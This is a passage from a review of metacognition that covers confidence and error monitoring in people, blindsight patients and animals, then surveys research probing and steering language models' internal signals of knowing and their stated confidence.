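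Charles and colleagues also looked for a brain response that normally appears within about a tenth of a second of an error. They found it only when participants had seen the digit, even when they compared seen and unseen digits with the same 50-millisecond delay. They propose that the brain detects errors both consciously, by evaluating each response, and unconsciously, by producing only a rough statistical estimate of confidence. *Working Memory and Consciousness* cites a later study that supports this division, in which people with schizophrenia were impaired in conscious but not unconscious error monitoring.

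However, these experiments show at most that people were unaware of the digit, not that they were unaware of monitoring their answers. A participant might have consciously sensed that she had pressed the wrong button without having seen the number. Similarly, *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* reports that people judging the orientation of faint patterns were sometimes confident while saying they saw nothing, but almost never the reverse. Koriat's account predicts this kind of conscious feeling with an unconscious source.

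In *Blind Insight*, too, people were conscious of their confidence but apparently not of what it was based on. The paper examined 33 people who did no better than chance overall at judging whether strings of letters followed a hidden set of rules. When they said they were guessing, they were right less often than chance, but when they had some confidence, they were right about half the time. Their confidence therefore carried some information about their accuracy, although their confident answers were still unreliable.

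### Did some awareness remain?

People may also say "unseen" when they have had a faint glimpse. The participants studied by Charles and colleagues were cautious about claiming to see a digit. When no digit was shown, they reported seeing one only 3% or 4% of the time. They may therefore have been weakly conscious of some of the digits they called "unseen".

Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, raise a similar objection to research on errors that people fail to notice. Eleven studies had found that the brain's error response was equally strong whether or not people noticed their errors, while six had found it stronger for noticed errors. Shalgi and Deouell asked people to judge whether each of their answers was right and bet money on that judgment. When people had made an error but bet heavily that they were right, the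 brain response was no stronger than after correct answers they were sure of. When they were unsure, the response was intermediate. This suggests that people half suspected many of the "unnoticed" errors in the earlier studies.

But this method could also hide unconscious monitoring. If an unconscious error signal makes people bet less, keeping only the trials with large bets removes those where the signal was strongest.

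*Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* tested whether people can judge the tilt of a pattern without any awareness of it. People judged the tilt in each of two displays, one of which contained no pattern, and chose the judgment they trusted more. They were not asked whether they saw anything. If they could judge tilt without awareness, they should have trusted both judgments equally. The researchers found no sign of this.

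However, they define awareness very broadly, counting any hunch as conscious if it helps people tell a real pattern from nothing. Under this definition, Charles and colleagues could not have found unconscious monitoring, because they tested for monitoring by asking people to judge their own answers. A narrower definition that equates awareness with visual experience allows that people can monitor things they don't see, but it doesn't settle whether they feel the monitoring itself.

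### Confidence in blindsight

People with blindsight answer questions about things they say they can't see. In an early experiment, a patient known as DB reached accurately for lights in the blind part of his visual field. These patients usually describe their answers as guesses. According to *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, their confidence is generally a poor guide to whether they are right, even in the rare cases when it is high. Blindsight is almost the opposite of monitoring without awareness, since the patients perform well but monitor poorly.

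Some of the evidence comes from asking people to bet on their answers. Someone who answers well but bets no more on right answers than on wrong ones is apparently unaware of which answers are right. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* describes a test in which a patient known as GY bet heavily on only 48% of his correct answers about the blind part of his visual field. But people who dislike losing money may bet cautiously even when they have some awareness, and the percentage can change with the size of the bets. The 48% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often he bet heavily on wrong answers.

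GY's results also suggest a limit on what people can do with unconscious information. *The nature of blindsight* describes a task in which he had to give the opposite of the correct answer, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left. He performed at chance, though he did well when asked for the correct answer. This supports Koriat's claim that awareness allows people to override an automatic response, but the evidence is about seeing rather than monitoring and comes from one patient.

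Blindsight may also involve some awareness. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* reports that all eight patients in a recent study sometimes had visual experiences or other sensations when something appeared in the blind part of their visual field. Four had them on more than 10% of trials, and one of the four was "confident about color but not shape".

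### Animals that decline difficult tests

Animals can't say what they feel, so researchers give them a way to avoid a test. David Smith's rhesus monkeys learned to skip patterns that were hard to classify. Rats can learn something similar. *Subjective decision threshold for accurate visual detection performance in rats* describes an experiment by Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal in which rats had to classify sounds as short or long. On some trials, a rat could decline the test for a small, certain reward, while on others it had no choice. The rats tended to decline the hardest sounds, and on difficult sounds they were more accurate when they had chosen to take the test than when they had no choice.

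Critics reply that a rat could do this without assessing its own knowledge, by learning from its rewards which sounds earn more food when it declines. Suppose that a correct answer earns four pellets, an error earns none and declining earns three. A rat that is always right about very short sounds averages four pellets for classifying them. If it is right about medium sounds only 55% of the time, it averages 2.2 pellets for classifying those, so it does better to decline.

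This can also explain why the rats did better on tests they chose. The same sound may seem slightly longer or shorter on different occasions, so a rat that declines whenever a sound seems medium will end up taking the easier tests. On this view, the rat is uncertain about the sound but does not represent its own uncertainty, much as Carruthers argues about people.

Smith and colleagues tried to rule out simple learning by delaying feedback until a monkey had completed several trials and then giving it out of order, so that the monkey could not easily connect rewards with particular patterns. The monkey still declined the difficult trials. This weakens the reward-based explanation, but the monkey could have been responding to how ambiguous a pattern looked.

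The psychologist Robert Hampton made that explanation less likely by testing memory. Two monkeys saw an image and, after a delay, chose whether to take a test on it. They chose before they saw the test's options, so they could not judge how hard the options looked. They were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. They also declined the test more often when Hampton left out the image.

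Even if the monkeys had merely learned to decline when no image came to mind, as a critic could argue, they could still have been monitoring their memories. Koriat similarly explains human feelings of knowing by how much comes to mind. The objection shows only that monkeys could monitor their memories without a concept of memory.

None of these experiments shows that the animals felt unsure. A person who says "no, I didn't see it" is usually describing her experience, but a monkey that makes the equivalent response may only be trying to get the most food. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* points out that even GY's tendency to say "no" disappeared when researchers told him to guess whenever he was unsure.

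### Why conscious thought may need confidence

In *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition* (2019), the philosopher Nicholas Shea and the neuroscientist Chris Frith start from global workspace theory, which researchers have also applied to machines. The theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Shea and Frith argue that sharing information this way would be of little use unless it came with a signal of how reliable it was.

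Suppose a woman remembers that a walk takes 40 minutes, but a map makes it look like 30. To combine the estimates, she needs to know how far to trust each one. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the estimates and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their reliabilities, a sensible combination is

$$x = \frac{w_1x_1 + w_2x_2}{w_1 + w_2}$$

If her memory is three times as reliable as her reading of the map, she should expect the walk to take 37.5 minutes. Without any information about reliability, she could only average the two estimates and get 35. Because memory and map reading are such different processes, she also needs a common scale for comparing them, and Shea and Frith think confidence provides it.

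The argument gives a good reason to expect confidence signals in conscious thought. But it does not show that such signals are always conscious, because the brain also automatically weighs sights and sounds by their reliability. It also does not show that confidence must have a felt quality of its own. A memory could simply influence the woman's decision more when its confidence signal is stronger.

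### What monitoring without awareness would show

If an experiment established that people can monitor themselves without awareness, it would show that they don't need a feeling for that task. Feelings could still do something when people have them, just as someone who walks home out of habit may need to think about the route if a road is closed.

A better test would compare felt and unfelt signals that carry the same information. Researchers could adapt GY's reversal task by training people to bet when an answer is likely to be right, then telling them to bet only when it is likely to be wrong. If people could reverse their bets immediately, but only when they reported a feeling, this would support Koriat's view that awareness gives people more control. This result would not show whether the control came from the feeling itself or just from the information being available.

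It would also be hard to show that people felt nothing. In the story experiment, they may have had faint feelings that they forgot before anyone asked, or that they did not connect with their strategies. Fernández Velasco and Loev think people can have epistemic feelings they are unable to report. People who report no feeling may therefore still have had one, though the missing report is no reason to assume that they did.

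## Do language models register internally whether they know an answer?

Researchers who study monkeys have to infer from an animal's choices whether it is monitoring its own memory. Those who study language models can also record the numbers inside a model while it answers a question, and change them to see what happens. This lets them investigate whether the model has a signal about its own knowledge, where that signal arises and whether it affects the model's behaviour. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no consensus on whether language models have metacognition, or even on what the word means when applied to them.

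### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of Peru is", it might give "Lima" a probability of 95%. A program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The model calculates the probabilities by processing each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which represent what the model has computed at that point in the text. Information can pass from earlier tokens to later ones but not back.

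Token probabilities are one possible sign of uncertainty, but they can mislead. A model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington" even though both answers name the same man. Researchers therefore also look at activations, mainly in two ways. A probe is a simple formula that they train to predict something from the activations, such as whether the model's answer will be right. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. If $h$ is the list of activations, $v$ the pattern and $\alpha$ the strength, the new activations are

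$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but the model may not use it. Steering tests whether changing the activations changes what the model does, but a large change may produce effects that never occur in normal use.

### Training a model to predict what it knows

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, trained models to estimate whether they knew an answer before giving one. The researchers had each model answer every trivia question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. If 20 answers were right, they put the probability that the model knew the answer at about 67%. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict this probability from the question alone.

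They measured success with the AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If there are no ties, the AUROC is the gamma correlation $G$ rescaled, with $\text{AUROC} = (1+G)/2$. The table shows results for the largest model.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all tasks except word problems |
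|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing short programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The model learned from trivia questions to estimate whether it knew an answer, and this ability carried over well to arithmetic but only weakly to most other tasks. The estimates also responded to new information. The model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the model's training had not included such articles.

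The model may have learned only which questions are hard for everyone, much as a monkey might decline a test because a pattern looks ambiguous. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them could answer. One model's estimates averaged 46% on the questions only it could answer and 41% on those only the other could. The other model's averages were 48% and 41%. The estimates therefore contained a little information specific to each model.

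### Recognising a name

Kadavath and colleagues created their signal by training, whereas Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one already in the model. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler patterns, to find patterns that distinguished the two groups.

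By the last token of a name, some patterns were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. The same patterns separated known from unknown names for all four kinds of name. One of the "unknown" patterns responded to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

These patterns also affected whether the model answered. Strengthening the unknown pattern made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even one about a famous basketball player. Removing that pattern made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known pattern reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about a player who did not exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1.

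Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Patterns that promote refusal seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. A familiar name activates "known answer" patterns, which suppress the refusal. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". Asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it apologised and said it could not answer. But when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" patterns, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess.

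The same mechanism can fail without interference from researchers. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known answer" patterns were weakly active, probably because the name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these patterns strongly enough, the model refused to answer.

This explains only part of what happens. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the activations by much more than they normally vary, and activating the "unknown name" patterns did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

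### Comparison with familiarity in people

The Karpathy error resembles what happened when Koriat asked students which state Yale University is in. A familiar name seems to have led both the language model and the students to look for an answer they did not have. The default refusal also resembles the early steps of Koriat and Levy-Sadot's model, in which a person who finds a question unfamiliar may stop and say she does not know the answer.

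But the evidence that familiarity is the cue is weaker for language models than for people. Schunn and colleagues separated familiarity from knowledge by showing people arithmetic problems many times while rarely letting them answer. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by how many facts the model got right, so the patterns they found may respond to stored facts rather than familiarity. The two usually go together, since a name that appears often in training text tends to appear with facts about the person. Researchers could separate them by training a model on text that repeats an invented name but contains almost no facts about the person. If the name then activated the "known" pattern, familiarity would be enough to produce it.

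The patterns may also help to control retrieval directly. In Gemma, strengthening the unknown pattern made the parts of the model that retrieve facts attend less to the name, even when the name was a known one. In people, by contrast, making the first word of a pair more familiar strengthened the feeling of knowing the second word but did not help them recall it. The Gemma result is closer to the source of activation confusion model, in which the feeling of knowing arises during retrieval, than to Hart's separate monitor.

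A person with a feeling of knowing can usually report it. Ferrando and colleagues tested for something similar by asking the model whether it was sure it knew each name. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the pattern that strongly affected refusals changed this only slightly.

### When a model computes its confidence

A model can also assess an answer it has already given, which is closer to a feeling of rightness. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* whether a model does this only on request or automatically after each answer. They mainly studied Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions.

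Each prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break and then an instruction to rate its confidence. Because information can't pass backwards, the activations at the line break could not depend on the request for a rating. If they already contained the confidence that the model later stated, it must have computed this without being asked. The researchers tested this in several ways:

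- **Steering.** Adding a high-confidence pattern at the line break raised the stated confidence, and a low-confidence pattern lowered it. Steering also worked at the last token before the rating, but in later layers. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.
- **Swapping.** The researchers replaced the activations at the line break with those from another question. If the model had been confident about the original question but not about the other one, its rating fell, though the question and answer in the prompt were the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions did not lower it in this way.
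- **Blocking.** Preventing the rating position from drawing directly on the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21%. Cutting the line break off from the answer changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers.

The order of the layers suggests that information about confidence passes from the answer to the line break and from there to the rating. This is good evidence that the model assesses its answers automatically, but the information probably takes other routes too. Cutting the rating off from the line break had an effect only with a shortened prompt. With the original, longer prompt, the information may have travelled through the tokens in between. The other main results also held for a model from another company and for other kinds of question. In a model that reasons at length before answering,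 information about confidence was spread over more of the text.

The researchers also tested whether the stored signal merely summarises the token probabilities of the answer, which would make it a little like fluency in people. Six measures based on those probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering the model just before it produced its answer left its stated confidence unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, using a partly separate process from the one that produced the answer.

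However, a richer signal isn't necessarily more accurate. The average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). Some of the additional information may therefore be unrelated to whether the answer is right, like the believability of premises, which makes people's answers to syllogisms feel more right.

### Signals before the answer

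Other researchers have found signals, before a model answers, of whether it will be right. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado and four colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations recorded after a model had read a question but before it produced any tokens. Probes trained on trivia predicted whether the model would be right, including on other sets of factual questions, and were more accurate than the model's own stated predictions. Ferrando and colleagues also found a pattern just before the answer that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same pattern responds to statements that something is unknown, such as that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

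The preprint *Knowing Before Speaking* (2026) compared questions that two models could and could not answer, measuring how widely each model spread its probability over possible next tokens and how much its activations varied within a layer. Both measures distinguished known from unknown questions, and the variation in activations did so most clearly about two-thirds of the way through the layers. A system that used these signals to decide when not to answer had an AUROC of 0.804.

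The preprint also reports a causal test, in which copying activations from a known question into the processing of an unknown one made the model concentrate its probability on fewer tokens. This shows that the activations affect how certain the output looks, but not that they represent whether the model knows the answer. The copied activations may have carried over the answer to the known question, which would also concentrate the probabilities.

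*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes read confidence most easily from the middle layers and were better calibrated than stated confidence. Signals therefore seem to exist before the answer, but Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence depended mainly on what happened after the answer. A probe could predict correctness even from the token just after the line break, where steering had no effect. Researchers can therefore easily read some information that doesn't affect the behaviour they are studying.

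### Using the signal to decide whether to answer

A second team led by Kumaran looked for a signal that models do use. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave four models 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. The models first had to choose an answer, then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to decline.

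The experiment let models decline to answer, much as Hampton let monkeys decline a memory test. The less confident a model had been when it had to answer, the more likely it was to decline later. Confidence predicted declining about ten times as strongly as the alternatives the researchers considered, such as the content of the question. The models' stated confidence also helped predict when they would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

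The researchers then changed the signal, which Hampton could not do with monkeys. Gemma declined less often when they steered it towards high confidence just before it responded, and more often when they steered it towards low confidence.

This is evidence of causation, but it is unclear what the steering changed. The researchers found the high-confidence pattern by comparing trials according to the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining. Adding the pattern may therefore have made the model less likely to choose the fifth option, declining, without changing any assessment of what it knew. The researchers attribute most of the effect to a shift in probability from declining to the real answers, but directly lowering the probability of declining would produce the same shift.

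A follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), avoids much of this problem by using activations from immediately after the answer, before the model was given any option to decline. A pattern taken from these activations could still influence the later decision. Stated confidence was also a better predictor of whether a model would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right. The signal may therefore represent something like commitment to an answer, which often indicates knowledge but is not the same thing.

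In other cases, a model's stated confidence does not reflect its internal information about whether an answer is correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which probes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, while the models' stated confidence on the same questions was close to chance.

### Two forms of self-assessment

Training can improve a model's estimates of its own accuracy, but it isn't obvious what the model learns. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied this in ten small open models. The models predicted their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. The researchers tested them on topics left out of training.

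Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with their accuracy at only 0.04. After training, the correlation between their predictions and their accuracy averaged 0.73. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the untrained models stated a number in words, whereas the researchers used a probe to read the trained models' predictions.

The predictions could follow either of two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Output consistency is how strongly it favours any one option, right or wrong. If there are $M$ options and the model gives option $i$ a probability of $p_i$, then

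$$\text{consistency} = 1 + \frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log M}$$

This is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always chooses the same one. The following example has four options.

| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for each option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 97% for the right option, 1% for each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% for one wrong option, 1% for each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

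Only the last row clearly separates accuracy from consistency. There, a model that has learned to predict its accuracy should give an estimate close to zero, while one that relies on consistency will give a high estimate.

On medical questions, one model, Qwen3.5-9B, made predictions about its own performance that correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It often predicted that it would do well on questions where it reliably chose a wrong answer, and it never predicted that it would do worse than chance. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

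Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic topics were closely related to one another, whereas the medical and scientific ones were not. When models trained on arithmetic faced questions about science or medicine, their predictions followed consistency rather than accuracy. Predictions were also closer to accuracy on individual questions that resembled the training data.

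The researchers call the use of consistency "first-person" metacognition because the model relies on a property of its own state. They compare the use of accuracy to what an outside observer could learn by watching how well the model does on different topics. The use of consistency appeared earlier in training and worked on unfamiliar topics. It still worked when the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, so it did not depend only on the final output.

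The first-person form closely resembles Koriat's account of confidence in people, in which a person is sure of an answer if she would probably choose it again. Both explain why confidence is misleading on deceptive questions. A model that has learned a falsehood from its training text may favour it as strongly as a fact, so the strength of its preference doesn't reveal the error.

The name "first-person" may be too strong, however. Training left the altered models unable to answer questions, so each was in effect a modified copy predicting what the original would do. The copy could have worked out its own answer and used the strength of its preference for that answer as the estimate. A different model with similar knowledge might predict the original just as well. Swapping the models, as Kadavath and colleagues did, would test this.

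### Reporting and shifting activations

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested more generally whether models can detect their own activations. They adapted neurofeedback, a method in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. They showed Llama and Qwen models sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 depending on how strongly it activated a chosen pattern inside the model. After seeing up to several hundred examples, the model had to label a new sentence. In another task, it had to write a sentence that would produce a given label.

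The models improved at labelling as they saw more examples. They did best when the pattern was related to morality, and they did better when it accounted for more of the variation in their activations. But they did much worse than an ideal observer with full access to the activations would. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity. The models could also write sentences that shifted the chosen pattern in the right direction, again most successfully for morality.

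A model might do all this without monitoring itself. If most sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts, the model can learn to label sentences by kindness, as could a person reading the same examples. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) objects that the experiments did not ensure privileged access, because they did not require the model to use information available only to itself.

One way to test this is to change the model's internal state directly and see whether its report changes. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it often did, and describes this as preliminary evidence of monitoring. But the intervention may have altered how the model interpreted the input sentence, which could change its report without any monitoring.

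The evidence for control is easier to check. A model that writes its own sentence can imitate the examples, and similar words produce similar activations. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) found that this imitation explained at least part of the effect. When the researchers held the sentence constant, so that a model could succeed only by processing the same words differently, three of the ten models still showed a small but statistically significant effect.

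## Does the confidence that models express track what they know?

People using a language model can't see its activations, so an internal signal of whether the model knows an answer helps them only if it affects something they can observe. Researchers look for such effects in the confidence a model states, its token probabilities (which some companies release along with the text), and choices such as declining a question or passing it to someone else.

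Like token probabilities, a model's statements about its confidence and its choices about whether to answer can be a poor guide to what it knows. A model may state low confidence because people usually write that way about obscure subjects, and it may rarely decline to answer because its training discouraged it.

### Games that avoid self-report

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) describes two games, inspired by tests for animals, in which a model has to use its confidence without reporting it.

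In the Delegate Game, the model first sees 50 questions with its own answers and a record of which questions a teammate got right. For each new question, it can then answer or delegate to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible, so a model that can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong should delegate those.

Ackerman tested models that six companies released between early 2024 and August 2025. The experiments used 447 difficult science questions and 500 factual ones, in both multiple-choice and short-answer versions. Each model had already answered the questions in an ordinary test, so Ackerman knew which ones it could get right.

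A model might delegate questions just because they look hard. Ackerman therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after accounting for other factors. Those factors included a question's topic and length and, where possible, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many models still tended to delegate the questions they had got wrong. But the highest partial correlation was only 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. A model can be confident and wrong, so Ackerman also looked at how evenly each model had spread its probability over the options in the earlier test. The partial correlation between this uncertainty and delegating reached almost 0.5. Models' choices about when to delegate therefore partly follow the uncertainty in their token probabilities.

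Newer models generally did better, but most models used their confidence poorly. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better team member would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Several delegated questions with numerical answers especially often, although they were better than average at those. When models chose to answer, nearly 30% of their answers differed from the ones they had given earlier, so their confidence may have changed too.

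Ackerman also asked models directly how likely they were to answer each question correctly. These stated estimates depended more on surface signs of difficulty than the models' choices in the game did, and in most cases they were less closely related to the model's earlier uncertainty. This suggests that choices are a better guide than statements to whatever signal the model has.

In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. The prompt tells it that this answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have said. Models change some answers whenever the wording of a prompt changes, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, which said that the earlier response had been lost. If a model changes a proportion $c_g$ of its answers in the game and $c_n$ in the neutral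 version, its score is

$$\frac{c_g - c_n}{1 - c_n}$$

A model that changed 60% of its answers in the game and 20% in the neutral version would score 0.5, about the same as the best models.

Models could also raise their scores by answering at random, picking implausible options or making their choices noisier. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1) passed checks meant to rule out all of these on both sets of multiple-choice questions. When they changed an answer, they tended to switch to the option they had originally ranked second.

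However, a model could do this by avoiding the obvious answer, which most other models would give. The Delegate Game has a similar weakness, because Ackerman accounted for what educated people are likely to know but not for what other language models know.

### Shared difficulty and self-knowledge

Suppose that two models, A and B, each get 45 of 50 easy questions right and 10 of 50 hard ones, though not the same ten. Model A expresses high confidence on every easy question and low confidence on every hard one. The gamma correlation between A's confidence and its accuracy is +0.95, but A's confidence predicts B's accuracy exactly as well, because it only separates the questions that are easy for both models from those that are hard for both. To show self-knowledge, A's confidence would have to be higher on the hard questions that A can answer and B can't.

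In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested 20 models for this ability. They used six sets of questions on general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming, and asked each model for a yes or no on whether it could answer each question.

They first used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden scales behind many responses. If all the models ranked questions by difficulty in the same way and differed only in their cut-offs for saying yes, then whenever two models disagreed, the one with the more lenient cut-off would be the one that said yes. If each model instead judged its own strengths, the stricter model would sometimes say yes when the more lenient one said no.

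The models' answers were closest to the first pattern on factual questions from which Moran and Whiting had removed the original Wikipedia passages. A single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The pattern was weaker for the other general-knowledge questions and for law. The mathematics and programming results did not fit the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat them as exploratory.

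They then tested self-knowledge more directly. For each pair of models, they took the questions that only one model said it could answer and checked whether that model did better on them. The average Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1 like gamma, was only 0.037 on the Wikipedia questions and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Even these small effects disappeared when they compared models of similar overall accuracy. A model that is more confident and more accurate than another will produce a positive tau even if its confidence doesn't track which questions it can answer.

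On one set of mathematics problems, the average was higher, at 0.072, and the effect remained among equally accurate models. But it came from pairs in which only one model was a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The reasoning models had often solved the problem before saying whether they could. Solving it first can be a sensible way to find out, but it does not show that a model can tell in advance whether it knows an answer.

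Moran and Whiting also asked a few models the same confidence questions 20 times each. In almost every case, the average judgement of all 20 models predicted a model's accuracy better than its own repeated judgements did. On mathematics, for example, the group's judgement predicted GPT-4o's accuracy with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o's own.

These results are strong evidence that what looks like self-knowledge in stated confidence is mostly knowledge of shared difficulty. They don't rule out a small amount of self-knowledge, such as Kadavath and colleagues found, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show differences in degree.

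Ackerman's results are compatible with this, because a model may delegate when it is uncertain and still be uncertain about mostly the same questions as other models. Repeating the Delegate Game while accounting for other models' uncertainty would show how much of the signal is specific to that model. People's confidence is also partly shared, since Koriat found that people are more confident when they choose the popular answer.

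### Different measures of the same model

Models can also assess an answer after giving it. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 questions in six areas, including learning made-up words and social reasoning. In five of these areas, the model chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The main measure is how much more often it withdrew wrong answers than right ones:

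$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right})$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average difference of 39 percentage points. Five models, including four versions of Google's Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. More accurate models were not generally better at selective withdrawal. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth for selective withdrawal, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for selective withdrawal. However, accurate models make few errors, so their selective withdrawal scores depend on only a few answers.

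In the sixth area, models first chose whether to answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and earn at most half, or decline and earn a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of these questions directly. Cacioli interprets this as the model monitoring its answers without regulating its behaviour beforehand. But a model should ask for a hint only if its chance of being right is below about one half. Sonnet's average score was 0.91 out of 1, so answering directly was usually the best choice.

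*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) studied stated confidence instead. Thirty-three models answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 (no better than chance) for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested came out in spring 2026, so later ones may do better.

On average, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in applied subjects such as law and medicine, with an AUROC of 0.75, and worst in natural science and formal reasoning, at about 0.66. Easier questions don't explain this, because the models were least accurate in the applied subjects. But results for individual models were unreliable. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses in one half barely predicted its pattern in the other, with a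 typical correlation of 0.16.

Even a real improvement in AUROC doesn't always mean better self-assessment. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.80 between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and the newer model was less confident in the errors it still made. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.77, but mainly because the newer model corrected 83% of the older one's confident errors. The newer Gemma was about as confident as before in the errors that remained.

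Twenty models took both of Cacioli's tests, and their results on one were unrelated to their results on the other (a correlation of 0.00). The table gives three examples. Cacioli later found a scoring error in a follow-up analysis of the first test, and the first two rows use the corrected figures.

| Model | Keeping or withdrawing answers | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Withdrew 95% of its right answers | 0.77 |
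| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kept 96% of its wrong answers | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Withdrew wrong answers 21 points more often than right ones | 0.51 |

The mismatch could come from the tests' different questions or from their different measures. Either way, a model that seems unable to assess itself on one test may do well on another.

The wording of the request also matters. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate each one from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, effort, ability and pleasantness. For most models, ratings of effort or ability predicted errors better than confidence did. The best scale beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC, depending on the models and the difficulty of the tasks. This exaggerates the advantage, because the researchers chose the best of seven scales after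 seeing the results. But effort added information when combined with confidence, while pleasantness added almost none.

Effort was most useful on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were more useful on factual recall. People also use effort as a cue, but a model's effort rating may only describe how hard the task looks. The researchers don't claim that it reflects genuine self-monitoring.

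### What training changes

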